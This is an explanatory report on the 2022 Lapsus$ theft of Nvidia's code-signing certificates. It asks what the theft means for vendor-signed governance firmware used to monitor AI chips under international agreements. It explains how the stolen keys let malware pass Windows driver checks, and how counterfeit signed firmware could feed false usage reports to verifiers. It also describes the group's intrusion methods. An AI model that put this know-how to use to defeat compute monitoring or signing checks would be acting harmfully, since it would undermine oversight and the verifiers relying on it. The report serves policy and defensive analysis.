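# The 2022 theft of Nvidia's code-signing certificates and trust in vendor-signed governance firmware

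## What is signed firmware, and why would anyone use it to check an AI agreement?

Firmware is the low-level software that a chip loads at start-up and that controls its hardware. Signed firmware carries a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and many modern chips run only firmware with a valid signature from the manufacturer. Some researchers and policy groups would like to use signed firmware to help enforce rules on AI. The manufacturer would write and sign governance firmware, which would measure, report or limit how owners use their chips. Chips already in data centres would accept it like any other update because it had the manufacturer's signature.

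In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, and leaked code-signing certificates with their private keys. Others then used the keys to sign malware that Windows accepted. These keys were for Windows software, and there is no published report that Lapsus$ took the separate keys that sign firmware for Nvidia's AI chips. Still, the leak shows that a vendor can lose control of its signing keys, which is a concern for any international agreement that would depend on them.

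### Signing a file

Take a hypothetical update file, 40 kilobytes long, that changes the temperature at which a chip slows down to protect itself. The vendor wants its customers to be able to tell that the file came from the vendor and that nobody altered it on the way. So the vendor first generates two mathematically linked numbers. One is the private key, which it keeps secret, since whoever holds a copy can sign as its owner. The other is the public key, which it gives to everyone. Signing and checking then go like this:

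1. The vendor runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that reduces a file of any length to a short number of fixed length (256 bits, for the common function SHA-256). Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
2. The vendor combines the hash with the private key. The result is the signature, which travels with the file.
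3. The device that receives the file computes the hash afresh, then uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. If there is no match, the device rejects the file.

With toy numbers the arithmetic of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, fits on the back of an envelope. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, and the private key 7. Suppose the update file hashes to 14. The vendor raises 14 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 20. That is the signature. The device knows only 33 and 3, so it cubes 20 to get 8,000 and divides by 33, and the remainder is 14, the same as the hash it has just computed. Had someone edited the file so that it hashed to 15, the check would have failed. To get the edited file through, a forger would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 15, and finding one is hard without the 7. (Here anyone could work out the 7, because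 33 is obviously 3 times 11. A real RSA key has a number of 600 digits or so in place of 33, and the scheme is safe only as long as nobody can split it.)

A valid signature therefore proves only that someone with the private key signed this particular file, not that the code is good. If a thief copies the key and signs a version of the update that removes the temperature limit, the file passes the check because the thief uses the same key and calculation as the vendor. The file would also pass if the vendor's engineers had removed the limit by mistake or on a government's orders.

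### Certificates, expiry and revocation

A public key is a number, and a computer can't tell from the number alone whose it is. A code-signing certificate states that a given public key belongs to a named software publisher. A certificate authority, a company that checks identities, issues the certificate and signs it with its own private key. Operating systems such as Windows come with a list of trusted authorities, so a PC can check the file's signature against the publisher's key and the certificate's signature against the authority's key.

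Certificates also expire, usually within a few years of being issued, which limits how long a forgotten or secretly stolen key stays useful. But strict expiry would break a lot of legitimate software. A program signed in 2020 under a certificate that expired in 2022 would fail the check in 2023, even if nobody had changed the program. Publishers usually avoid this with a trusted timestamp. When they sign a program, they send a hash of the signature to an independent timestamping service, which signs a statement of the date and time. A computer that checks the file years later can then test whether the certificate was valid on that date.

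If a key has been stolen, waiting for it to expire may not be enough. Revocation means telling the devices that check signatures to stop accepting a key or certificate. The certificate authority revokes certificates, and either publishes a list of revoked ones or answers queries online. The record can include the date of the compromise. If signatures are timestamped, a computer can use that date to keep accepting what the publisher signed before the theft and reject anything signed afterwards. Revocation works only if the computer receives this information and acts on it.

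An intruder can copy a signing key stored on an office computer as easily as any other file, so careful publishers keep theirs in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures on request and never releases the key. The CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that writes the rules for publicly trusted certificates, required such hardware for all code-signing keys from June 2023, more than a year after the Nvidia theft. A module prevents an intruder from copying the key, but it does much less to stop one who has broken into the vendor's signing system and can request signatures.

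### From Windows to the chip

Firmware relies on the same kind of signature, but the check happens as the chip starts up, before there is an operating system or a list of certificate authorities to consult. The manufacturer instead builds the starting point for signature checks into the chip. This fixed hardware, code and public key are together called the root of trust.

Secure boot is a start-up process that runs only firmware with a valid signature. Typically, the root of trust checks the first piece of firmware, that piece checks the next, and so on until the chip is running. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the iPhone as an example in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). A security module in Apple's phones and laptops ensures that they run only legitimate firmware and operating systems.

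Signatures on old firmware stay valid after an update. If version 5 has a security hole and version 6 repairs it, an attacker could reinstall version 5 and get the hole back. Rollback protection stops a chip from loading firmware older than a set version, using a counter that can only go up.

Attestation lets someone at a distance check which firmware a chip is running. The chip produces a report identifying its firmware and signs it with its own key, which is stored inside the chip. According to CNAS, Google already uses a hardware-based method to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The vendor holds a separate key for signing firmware, so stealing one key does not give a thief the other.

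### Twenty million chips

An agreement between rival states might require, for instance, that nobody deploys a powerful new AI model widely until it has passed certain safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may be unwilling to accept such limits if they cannot trust others to keep to them, since a state that kept to them alone could fall behind. An agreement therefore needs a verifier, the party that wants evidence about the conduct of the host, which is the company or state that physically holds the chips. The verifier needs to know that the host's account of its large AI projects is true and that the host isn't running others in secret.

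Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that could supply this evidence. One uses features built into the chips. Two use separate devices that would tap the network traffic between chips or measure things like power consumption. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues rate the on-chip layer highest for how much it could reveal about what the chips are doing, but acknowledge that it has unsolved technical problems.

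A redesign can't change AI chips that have already shipped. By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. The total counts deliveries, so some of the chips were not yet running. The notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* add that the total doesn't subtract retired chips, which probably matters little, and that most of the underlying estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The number is higher by now. Google's TPU chips alone added about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Each vendor signs firmware for its own products, so an update from Nvidia would reach about half of the installed chips at best.

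In December 2024 CNAS wrote that neither exporters nor officials at the US Commerce Department had a reliable way to tell who possessed AI chips after export, or what the owners were doing with them. It described a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

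These chips stay useful for years. Epoch AI found that, for leading designs, the median time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Chips no longer used for frontier training can still do other work, and Epoch AI puts a chip's typical working life at three to six years. By December 2025, Nvidia was already selling the successor to its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Even so, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips that month, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank.

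Building the monitoring only into new chips would leave a large amount of computing power unmonitored, even if growth soon made today's chips a small share of the total. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it kept tripling, today's chips would make up a third of the total in a year and a ninth in two. But major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, a figure that critics of a tight legal deadline cite in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and every chip sold in the meantime would lack the monitoring. At the 2025 growth rate, a two-year wait would leave nine times today's computing power in unmonitored hardware when the first redesigned chip shipped. The new chips would need another seven or eight months of sales to exceed the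 old ones in total computing power.

A firmware update is one of the few ways to add a function to a chip without changing the hardware. In an earlier report, CNAS (January 2024) asked whether new export rules could be applied to chips through "a simple software update, backed by secure hardware". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, wants chips to prove their location to within about 50 miles by answering a timed signal, and says a software update would be enough for this narrower purpose. Transformer cites an estimate from the research group IAPS that switching on dormant location features could take as little as six months.

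It is less clear how much today's chips could support beyond location. CNAS thinks chips from the leading firms already have many of the features that restriction and verification would need. It also says vendors don't typically design those features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, a description that fits a state hosting its own chips fairly well. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need replacing, and say external devices may be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. They may be right, but someone would have to design, build and install those devices in data centres around the world, whereas vendors already distribute firmware updates.

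Even if the hardware works as intended, a chip with secure boot will run any firmware signed with the vendor's key, whether that is an accurate usage meter or a counterfeit that reports whatever the host wants the verifier to see. What happens if someone steals the key, its owner misuses it, or the host never trusted that owner?

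## What did Lapsus$ take from Nvidia, and how were the certificates used?

Nvidia discovered the break-in on 23 February 2022, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2022). The hackers may have been inside for about a week by then, since Bloomberg's *Two British Teens and Their Audacious Hack of Nvidia, Grand Theft Auto* (2023), which draws on evidence from the later criminal trial in London, dates the attack to 15 February. Prosecutors told the jury that the hackers got in by taking over two contractors' accounts, Gulf News reported in *Two teens accused of masterminding hacks on Grand Theft Auto and Uber*. Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and two US officials told Bloomberg that the government at first feared a Russian operation.

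### The demands

The Telegraph, a British newspaper, broke the news on 25 February. Lapsus$ claimed responsibility the next day and said it had copied a terabyte of data, according to HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak*. The group also alleged that Nvidia had hacked it back and encrypted the virtual machine where it kept the files. Lapsus$ nevertheless posted what it described as the hashed passwords of all Nvidia employees by 28 February, along with a link to "part one" of the data, according to Vumetric's *Hackers to NVIDIA* (2022). The group said this part contained source code and secret material from Nvidia's graphics driver, the program through which an operating system controls a graphics card.

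Lapsus$ did not ask for money at first, but demanded that Nvidia remove Lite Hash Rate (LHR), a limit that made some gaming cards worse at mining cryptocurrency. The security company Sophos quoted the group's message: "we want nvidia to push an update for all 30 series firmware". Lapsus$ threatened to leak a large folder of hardware files if Nvidia refused. Miners had been causing a shortage of cards, and Nvidia wanted to make its gaming cards less attractive to them, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022). LHR was a bit like governance firmware because a vendor was using it to restrict what owners could do with their chips, though Nvidia's reasons were commercial.

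Lapsus$ also tried to sell its own way around the limit for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. Digital Trends reported that this tool apparently worked without changing the card's firmware. A group that could sign Nvidia firmware would have had less need to sell such a workaround or to ask Nvidia for an update, which weakly suggests that Lapsus$ lacked the firmware keys.

On 1 March Lapsus$ raised its demands. It told Nvidia to make the drivers for all its cards, including future ones, open source by that Friday, or it would publish the hardware folder, which it said held 250 gigabytes. Prosecutors later said the group had also demanded a ransom. According to Bloomberg, none of the companies Lapsus$ attacked has admitted paying.

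### What Nvidia confirmed and what came out

Nvidia confirmed the theft on the same day, 1 March. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, a spokesperson said the intruder had taken "employee credentials and some NVIDIA proprietary information" and had begun to leak it. The company said it had found no evidence of ransomware and expected no disruption to its business, and that it had strengthened its network, hired outside specialists and informed the police. The spokesperson didn't say how much data was taken or mention certificates or signing keys.

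The terabyte is therefore the group's own figure. Prosecutors said that the hackers took as much as a terabyte. The amount published is easier to check, but reports of it also differ. When the first signed malware appeared, Lapsus$ had released about 20 gigabytes, including the two certificates, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Bloomberg reported 80 gigabytes after the trial. The highest figure, about 150 gigabytes, comes from the *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and industry experts. Lapsus$ published in instalments, so the sources may have counted at different times. If the Board's figure is right and the group did have a terabyte, about 85% of the data never became public.

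The breach exposed email addresses and password hashes for 71,300 accounts, according to *NVIDIA Data Breach* (2022), an entry in Have I Been Pwned's searchable database of leaked accounts. Nvidia had roughly 22,000 employees at the time, so the list probably includes former staff, contractors or accounts that didn't belong to a single person. Hashing doesn't protect a weak password for long, because an attacker can hash billions of guesses and look for matches. Hackers cracked many of the Nvidia hashes and shared the passwords.

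Bloomberg described the stolen terabyte as "commercially sensitive company software known as firmware", but Lapsus$ claimed to have schematics and the credentials as well as the source code of both drivers and firmware. A programmer with only the source code can look for security holes in Nvidia's firmware or write a modified version, but can't sign that version.

### Two expired certificates

Nvidia's developers had used the two leaked certificates, both issued by the certificate authority VeriSign, to sign drivers and other Windows programs. One was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, so both had expired more than three years before the theft, and Nvidia could no longer use them for new releases. But the private keys were still on a system that the hackers could reach.

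Other people were soon using them. Researchers found the first samples within days of the leak, and by 5 March Lawrence Abrams had reported the finds at BleepingComputer, a security news site. The samples were on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have many antivirus programs scan it. Several were well-known hacking tools that now carried Nvidia's signature:

- Mimikatz extracts passwords and password hashes from a Windows computer's memory, which an intruder can use to move on to other machines.
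- Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for testing a company's defences, popular with criminals too. Its "beacon" sits on the victim's computer and carries out commands from a distant operator.
- Remote-access trojans give an attacker control of someone else's computer. One of the samples was Quasar RAT, according to Cyware, a firm that tracks security threats.

There was also a signed Windows driver, potentially more dangerous than an ordinary program. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where malicious code can switch off the software meant to detect it. Modern versions of Windows normally refuse to load a kernel driver without an acceptable signature. All the malware found at that point used the certificate that expired in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. Windows still accepted drivers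 signed with it because Microsoft had exempted old certificates to keep old devices working.

Nvidia's name also helps an attacker in less technical ways. An employee who sees a prompt from "NVIDIA Corporation" has little reason to be suspicious, since millions of PCs contain the company's graphics cards. Some security tools also treat files from established publishers more leniently. Defenders who blocked everything signed with the leaked certificates risked disabling genuine older Nvidia drivers.

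A sample on VirusTotal doesn't prove that anyone attacked a real victim with it, since researchers could have signed and uploaded some of the files to test whether the leaked keys worked. But there is later evidence of real misuse. *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain*, a Sophos study of a family of malicious drivers, found that one version was signed with the leaked Nvidia certificate, which the certificate authority had by then revoked. Sophos considered it much harder to get a malicious driver legitimately signed than to write one, and the Lapsus$ leak let attackers sign drivers themselves.

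### How Lapsus$ got into its victims

In August 2023, the Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Lapsus$ had 8 to 10 known members as of April 2022, mostly in the UK and Brazil. The board received no evidence linking the group to any state. It studied several related groups together because researchers had trouble telling their attacks apart. None of these groups used a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Any flaws they exploited were well known and already had fixes available.

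Lapsus$ mostly went after people and their login details. The hackers bought stolen passwords from criminal brokers, or called a help desk and posed as an employee who needed a password reset. Many companies also require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message. To intercept the code, the hackers used a "SIM swap". They got into a phone company's customer-management tools, often through an employee's or contractor's account, and moved the victim's number to their own SIM card. If the company used approval requests in an app instead, the hackers could send one after another, sometimes late at night, until the tired employee approved one. Lapsus$ also advertised for insiders, and offered phone-company staff as much as $20,000 a week to carry out SIM swaps.

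Once inside, the hackers looked for improperly stored credentials. The Board's examples include administrator passwords in a spreadsheet and cloud access keys in Slack, an office messaging service. An estimated 40 to 60% of Lapsus$ break-ins also involved weaknesses in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions. The hackers often got in through contractors, who tend to have access to a client's systems without its direct supervision. The prosecutors' account of the Nvidia attack fits this pattern.

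Robert Joyce, who sat on the Cyber Safety Review Board while running cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, called Lapsus$'s methods "surprisingly low-cost and well-known" in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (2023). Alexander Martin wrote in *Autistic teen behind spate of Lapsus$ hacks sentenced to indefinite hospital stay* that the group's hacks often took "very little if any technical ability to exploit vulnerabilities".

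However, some of the attacks the Board studied required a good understanding of how the victim's engineers worked, and a prosecutor at the London trial called one defendant "highly competent and a genius". Lapsus$ also failed against some targets. Companies with several layers of defence held up best, particularly those whose staff logged in with physical security keys, which don't produce a code that a caller can talk someone into revealing.

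Still, breaking into one of the world's leading chip designers evidently didn't require a state's resources. The Board asked how companies breached by a loose group that included several juveniles would fare against a hostile government. That question matters for governance firmware because a state hoping to cheat on an AI agreement would look specifically for the firmware keys and could spend years on it. Lapsus$ wanted attention and perhaps some money, and happened to copy signing keys along with everything else. Nvidia may guard the firmware keys much better than it guarded a pair of expired Windows certificates.

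### The prosecutions

British police first arrested Arion Kurtaj, a teenager from Oxfordshire, on 24 January 2022, about three weeks before the attack on Nvidia, and seized his phones and laptops. They arrested him again on 30 March and found he had a new phone and laptop. He was 16 or 17 during the period covered by the charges, according to the Court of Appeal's *Arion Kurtaj v R* (2025). His co-defendant, Thalha Jubair, was about a year younger. The press couldn't name Jubair at the time of the trial, but the 2025 judgment does because he is now an adult.

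A judge found Kurtaj unfit to stand trial after three psychiatrists assessed him, so the jury at Southwark Crown Court had to decide only whether he had done what the prosecution alleged, not whether he was guilty. In August 2023 it found that he had done so on all 12 counts. It convicted Jubair of hacking, fraud and blackmail against Nvidia and cleared him of two other charges, according to the report quoted in Slashdot's *Teenagers Convicted of Grand Theft Auto, Nvidia Lapsus$ Hacks in the UK*.

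That December, Kurtaj received an indefinite hospital order and Jubair received a youth rehabilitation order with 18 months of supervision, according to the City of London Police. Kurtaj had also hacked Uber and Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto, while on bail. Martin reported that other suspects were still at large.

### What remains unknown about Nvidia's breach

The trial established who took part in the attack but left many technical details undisclosed. Nvidia's senior director for software product security gave evidence and produced an internal threat report detailing the attack. The Court of Appeal's summary of the evidence mentions the report but does not describe how the hackers moved through the network.

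The Board's review doesn't fill the gap, because it kept the victims anonymous. It lists the theft of the two certificates as an attack on "a technology company", and only the footnotes, which cite articles about Nvidia, identify the company. The Board approached 12 organisations that the hackers had targeted. Six took part, four declined and two never replied. The Board didn't publish which organisations took part, so Nvidia may or may not have been one of them.

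There is no public explanation of how the hackers got from two contractors' accounts to the private keys, or why Nvidia still had a key whose certificate had expired in 2014. Because the keys leaked, at least one copy of each must have been stored outside a hardware security module.

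## Why did Windows accept signatures from expired certificates?

When Microsoft tightened its rules for Windows drivers in 2016, it made an exception so that old hardware would keep working. Windows would still load a driver signed with a publisher's own certificate if the certificate was issued before 29 July 2015, even if the certificate had since expired or the driver was new. Anyone with the private key for such a certificate could therefore sign a new driver that Windows would load under the exception.

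### From publishers' signatures to Microsoft's

Microsoft began requiring signatures on kernel drivers with the 64-bit version of Windows Vista, according to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. At first, publishers signed their own drivers. Nvidia could sign a driver with a certificate from VeriSign, and Windows could trace the signature back to VeriSign, which Microsoft had vouched for. A driver signed this way, with the publisher's certificate rather than by Microsoft, is called a cross-signed driver.

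Microsoft didn't inspect these drivers. Waxman (2026), who works at Microsoft, wrote in *Advancing Windows driver security* that the programme offered "zero assurances" about the code's security or compatibility. The programme also relied on every publisher to protect its own private key, which Waxman says led to abuse and theft.

Microsoft planned to take over the signing with Windows 10, which came out on 29 July 2015. Publishers would submit each new kernel driver through an online portal, and Microsoft would sign it. But the company and the industry weren't ready, Microsoft (2016) explained, so for a year this was a policy that Windows didn't enforce. Enforcement began with version 1607 of Windows 10 in the summer of 2016. Even then, as Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy* sets out, Windows still accepted a cross-signed driver if any one of these was true:

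1. The owner had upgraded the PC from an earlier release of Windows instead of installing version 1607 afresh.
2. Secure Boot, the PC's check on the software that starts it up, was off.
3. The publisher's certificate dated from before 29 July 2015 and came from an authority in the cross-signing programme.

Windows also let drivers that a PC needs to start load even if they broke the new rule, because blocking one could leave the machine unable to boot. A compatibility tool removed them afterwards.

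The first two exceptions depended on how a PC was set up. The third applied even to a new PC with Secure Boot on, which made it the most useful to an attacker. OSR, a firm that specialises in Windows drivers, reported in *Driver signing Windows 10* that this exception was meant to give driver developers some "breathing room", and that it would cover Windows 10 on PCs but not the next version of Windows Server.

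### A new driver with an old certificate

Microsoft wanted Windows to keep accepting old drivers, but the third exception checked the age of the certificate rather than the age of the driver. An old certificate reliably indicates an old driver only if publishers stop using their old keys and nobody else obtains them.

Suppose that in March 2022 someone writes a driver that shuts down antivirus software, and signs it with the key for Nvidia's 2011 certificate. The victim has a new PC with Secure Boot on. In simplified form, Windows makes these checks:

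1. It computes the driver's hash and checks the signature against the public key in Nvidia's certificate. They match, because the attacker has the real private key.
2. It traces the certificate to VeriSign, an authority in the cross-signing programme. This works too, because the certificate is genuine.
3. It looks at the certificate's date of issue. Since 2011 is before the cut-off, the driver doesn't need Microsoft's signature.

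The driver loads even though none of the three checks has established when it was signed. A trusted timestamp would normally supply that date. Windows required one only for certificates issued after 29 July 2015, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* adds that Microsoft had always tolerated expired certificates on drivers so that computers wouldn't fail just because a date had passed.

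Microsoft could have written the exception more narrowly. If Windows had required a trusted timestamp from before the cut-off, an honest timestamping service would have dated the attacker's driver to 2022 and Windows would have rejected it. However, genuine old drivers without a timestamp would also have stopped working. Microsoft could also have listed the old drivers it was willing to accept, which would have meant finding out which ones people still used. Either change would have made the stolen key much less useful for getting into the kernel.

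The exception covered both leaked certificates. According to ThreatDown, the second was issued two days before the cut-off, which makes the date 27 July 2015. Nvidia may have timed this deliberately, since a certificate from that week let a publisher keep signing its own drivers for three more years without sending them to Microsoft.

The rule doesn't depend on when a certificate expires, so both stolen certificates qualified. The security researcher Bill Demirkapi said at the time that Windows still allowed both for signing drivers. Some of the early coverage confused the date of issue with the date of expiry. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) set apart the certificate that ran until 2018 because it had "expired after the cut-off date", and Tom's Hardware called the one that expired in 2014 the more problematic of the two. All the malware that researchers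 had found by then did use the older certificate.

This exception applies to kernel drivers. Windows will generally run an ordinary program with no signature, so a tool like Mimikatz didn't need the exception, and Nvidia's signature only made it look more legitimate.

### Why blocking was slow

After a certificate authority revokes a certificate, each PC still has to receive that information. A PC can't check with the authority every time it loads a driver, because it loads many drivers, including the network card's, before it is online. ThreatDown wrote that, in practice, Microsoft would have to issue a Windows update adding the Nvidia certificates to each PC's list of untrusted certificates. It thought Microsoft might be reluctant to do this because Nvidia's genuine drivers were signed with the same certificates.

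Suppose a school's computers have graphics cards from 2012, and Nvidia signed the last driver for those cards in 2013 with the certificate that later leaked. If Microsoft blocks everything signed with that certificate, Windows rejects the school's driver along with the malware. The school then needs a replacement driver with an acceptable signature, but Nvidia may have stopped supporting the card years ago. Microsoft would definitely cause faults on many such computers in order to prevent attacks that might happen on some of them. Exempting files with a trusted timestamp from before the theft would do less damage, but it wouldn't help the school if its driver had no timestamp.

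In Vumetric's *How Microsoft blocks vulnerable and malicious drivers in Defender* (2022), Microsoft gave much the same reason for its caution about revocation: "If we revoke that, everyone's devices may stop working." It said it needed a more precise tool while it worked towards revocation, and pointed to its Vulnerable Driver Blocklist. Before adding an entry, Microsoft considers how many devices would stop working and whether the vendor has a fix.

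The blocklist can include certificates that attackers have used to sign malware, as well as individual drivers. Microsoft typically updates it only once or twice a year, with each major release of Windows. It often holds back some blocks until its partners have moved their customers to newer drivers, so the list inside Windows is usually less complete than the one administrators can download and install. Microsoft warns that blocking a driver can still make a device malfunction or, in rare cases, crash Windows.

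In early 2022 many PCs weren't using the blocklist anyway. Microsoft had introduced it as an optional feature of Windows 10, active only on machines with an extra form of memory protection or in a restricted mode called S mode. Windows 11 version 22H2, released later that year, turned it on by default for all devices.

Will Dormann, a security researcher, then discovered that PCs with the feature switched on used whichever list came with their installed version of Windows and never downloaded a newer one. On a fully patched Windows 10 machine, the list dated from 12 December 2019, according to The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for three years*. Even if Microsoft had added the Nvidia certificates on the day they leaked, that machine's list would not have included them, because it was already more than two years old. Microsoft released a fix in October 2022, eight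 months after the theft.

Companies could protect themselves sooner. Soon after the leak, David Weston, Microsoft's vice president for operating system security, posted advice on how administrators could control which Nvidia drivers their PCs would load. But this took some expertise, and Tom's Hardware hoped that Microsoft would protect everyone else with an update.

The certificate authority revoked the certificate that attackers were using. Sophos described it as already revoked when it reported on drivers that had appeared in August and September 2022. But people have kept finding files that carry the signature. MalwareBazaar, a public database of malware samples, has a detection rule for programs signed with the leaked certificate and built after 1 March 2022. The rule recorded 45 matches between 7 March 2022 and 19 March 2026. That is a small number for four years, and some of the files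 may never have reached a victim, but some attackers evidently still wanted the signature long after the certificate was revoked.

### What attackers did next

The malicious driver that Sophos studied came from attackers linked to the Cuba ransomware. Ransomware gangs usually try to disable a victim's security software before encrypting files, which is why they want a driver in the kernel. Alongside one copy of the driver, Sophos found a list of 186 program files from security products, apparently the intended targets.

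At the start of 2022 the attackers exploited a flaw in a genuine driver from the antivirus company Avast. By August the security firm Palo Alto Networks had seen them switch to their own driver, which had Nvidia's signature. Sophos searched for related files and found 11 versions of the driver. One had Nvidia's signature, three had signatures from two Chinese companies, and seven had Microsoft's.

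Sophos interpreted this as a move towards more trusted signatures: first stolen certificates, then valid ones of doubtful origin, and finally Microsoft's own. But the drivers reached VirusTotal in a different order. Three with Microsoft's signature appeared in August, the one with Nvidia's on 20 September, and four more with Microsoft's in October. A file can reach VirusTotal long after attackers first use it, so these dates don't disprove Sophos's account, but the attackers were probably using several signatures at once.

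Sophos wrote that the attackers had "somehow" managed to get Microsoft to sign the driver, and didn't suggest that anyone had stolen Microsoft's key. Under the 2016 rule, a key stolen from a publisher was no longer enough to get a new driver accepted, unless one of the exceptions applied. But attackers could still try to get a malicious driver past Microsoft's review, and this group succeeded at least seven times. In the attack that Sophos investigated, the driver failed to shut down Sophos's products, and Sophos staff removed the intruders before they could deploy ransomware.

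The exception for old certificates was also a much bigger problem than the Nvidia leak. In July 2023 Cisco Talos reported that several groups had used it to deploy thousands of malicious drivers without submitting any of them to Microsoft. Attackers falsified the signing date and used old certificates whose private keys had leaked, a technique that had been public since 2018, more than three years before Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia. More than a dozen of these certificates were available online in a single file, including some from the 2015 breach of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. Nvidia's certificates weren't among those Talos named.

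In response, Microsoft blocked every certificate that Talos had identified, including those in the names of both Chinese companies from the Sophos study. Sophos had first traced a driver signed in the name of one of them, Zhuhai Liancheng Technology, to July 2022, and nobody had revoked the certificate by the time Sophos published its study that December. If Talos was describing the same certificate, attackers may have been able to use it for about a year before Microsoft blocked it.

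Blocking certificates one at a time left the exception in place. An attacker who obtained any other key from before the cut-off could still use it until someone noticed the malware and told Microsoft. Nobody outside the publishers could know how many copies of these keys remained on old office computers.

### The end of default trust in 2026

On 26 March 2026, four years after the Nvidia leak, Microsoft announced that it would stop trusting cross-signed drivers by default. It had closed the cross-signing programme in 2021, and all the certificates had since expired, but Windows still accepted them in some cases. Under the new policy, which began with the April 2026 update, Windows loads a kernel driver only if Microsoft has signed it through its certification programme or an allow list covers it.

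To get a driver certified, a publisher must pass an identity check and submit test results showing that the driver works with Windows. Microsoft scans the driver for malware and signs it with a key that Microsoft keeps. The allow list is for widely used older drivers with a good reputation. Waxman wrote that Microsoft compiled it using two years of data on billions of driver loads from PCs and servers.

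Before the new policy takes effect on a machine, Windows runs an evaluation period in which it records any driver the policy would block but still lets it load. The original plan set a minimum of 100 hours of use and three restarts, or two on a server. Microsoft raised the minimum use to 250 hours starting 9 June 2026, according to an editor's note added to Waxman's post. An office PC that is on for eight hours a day would take just over six working weeks to reach 250 hours, and a server that runs continuously would take about ten and a half days.

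Windows resets both counters to zero if it finds a driver that the policy would block, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*. A laboratory that uses an unlisted driver for an old instrument every week may therefore never reach enforcement. Microsoft intended this so that the instrument would keep working, but the laboratory's PC also continues to accept other cross-signed drivers unless Microsoft has blocked them separately. A malicious driver that loads during the evaluation would presumably also reset the counters, helping to keep the old rule in force.

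The policy covers Windows 11 versions 24H2, 25H2 and 26H1, Windows Server 2025, and all future versions of both systems. It doesn't cover Windows 10, for which Microsoft wrote the original exception.

Administrators can also switch the policy off. This originally meant temporarily turning off Secure Boot and deleting files by hand, but since the July 2026 update it has taken one command and a restart. Microsoft advises against it. An attacker normally needs administrator rights to install a driver, and one who has them might be able to turn off the policy too. An organisation that controls its PCs' Secure Boot keys can also authorise private drivers that Microsoft has never seen. That freedom is sensible for a company protecting its own computers, but it would be a serious weakness in governance firmware, where the owner of the chips is the party under inspection.

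The keys that Lapsus$ leaked can still produce mathematically valid signatures, and no update can change that. A new driver signed with one of them should fail to load on a Windows 11 PC that enforces the new policy, but it may still run in the kernel on an old Windows 10 machine that never received a block. The harm the stolen keys can do therefore depends on the rules each computer applies and whether anyone has updated those rules.

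## How does an Nvidia AI chip decide which firmware to run, and did the theft reach those keys?

An H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it checks the signatures itself each time it starts. Nvidia signs this firmware with different private keys from the ones that leaked in 2022. There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained the firmware keys, although most of what the group claimed to have stolen never became public.

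Nvidia publishes fairly little about how the checks work. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM and Ohio State University, complained in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that Nvidia documents some of the chip's security components only in diagrams. They worked out much of the rest by intercepting the messages between an H100 and its driver and comparing them with Nvidia's patents. Another useful source is the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, written for the developers of nova, an open-source driver for Nvidia chips.

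### From power-on to running firmware

An H100 card keeps some of its firmware in a small memory chip on the circuit board. On one version of the card this holds 8 megabits, or one megabyte, according to a product brief from Nvidia (2022). The rest usually comes with the driver, and the server sends it to the chip at each start. The checks run in this order:

1. On boards that have one, a separate security chip called the CEC, made by Microchip, checks the firmware in the board's memory before the main chip can start from it.
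2. A small processor inside the main chip, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), starts as soon as the power comes on. Its first instructions are in read-only memory, so no update can change them, and they check the FSP's own firmware. On a board with a CEC, this firmware therefore has to pass two checks.
3. The driver puts two more pieces of firmware into the server's memory and sends the FSP a message about the smaller one. The message gives its location, a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts this piece.
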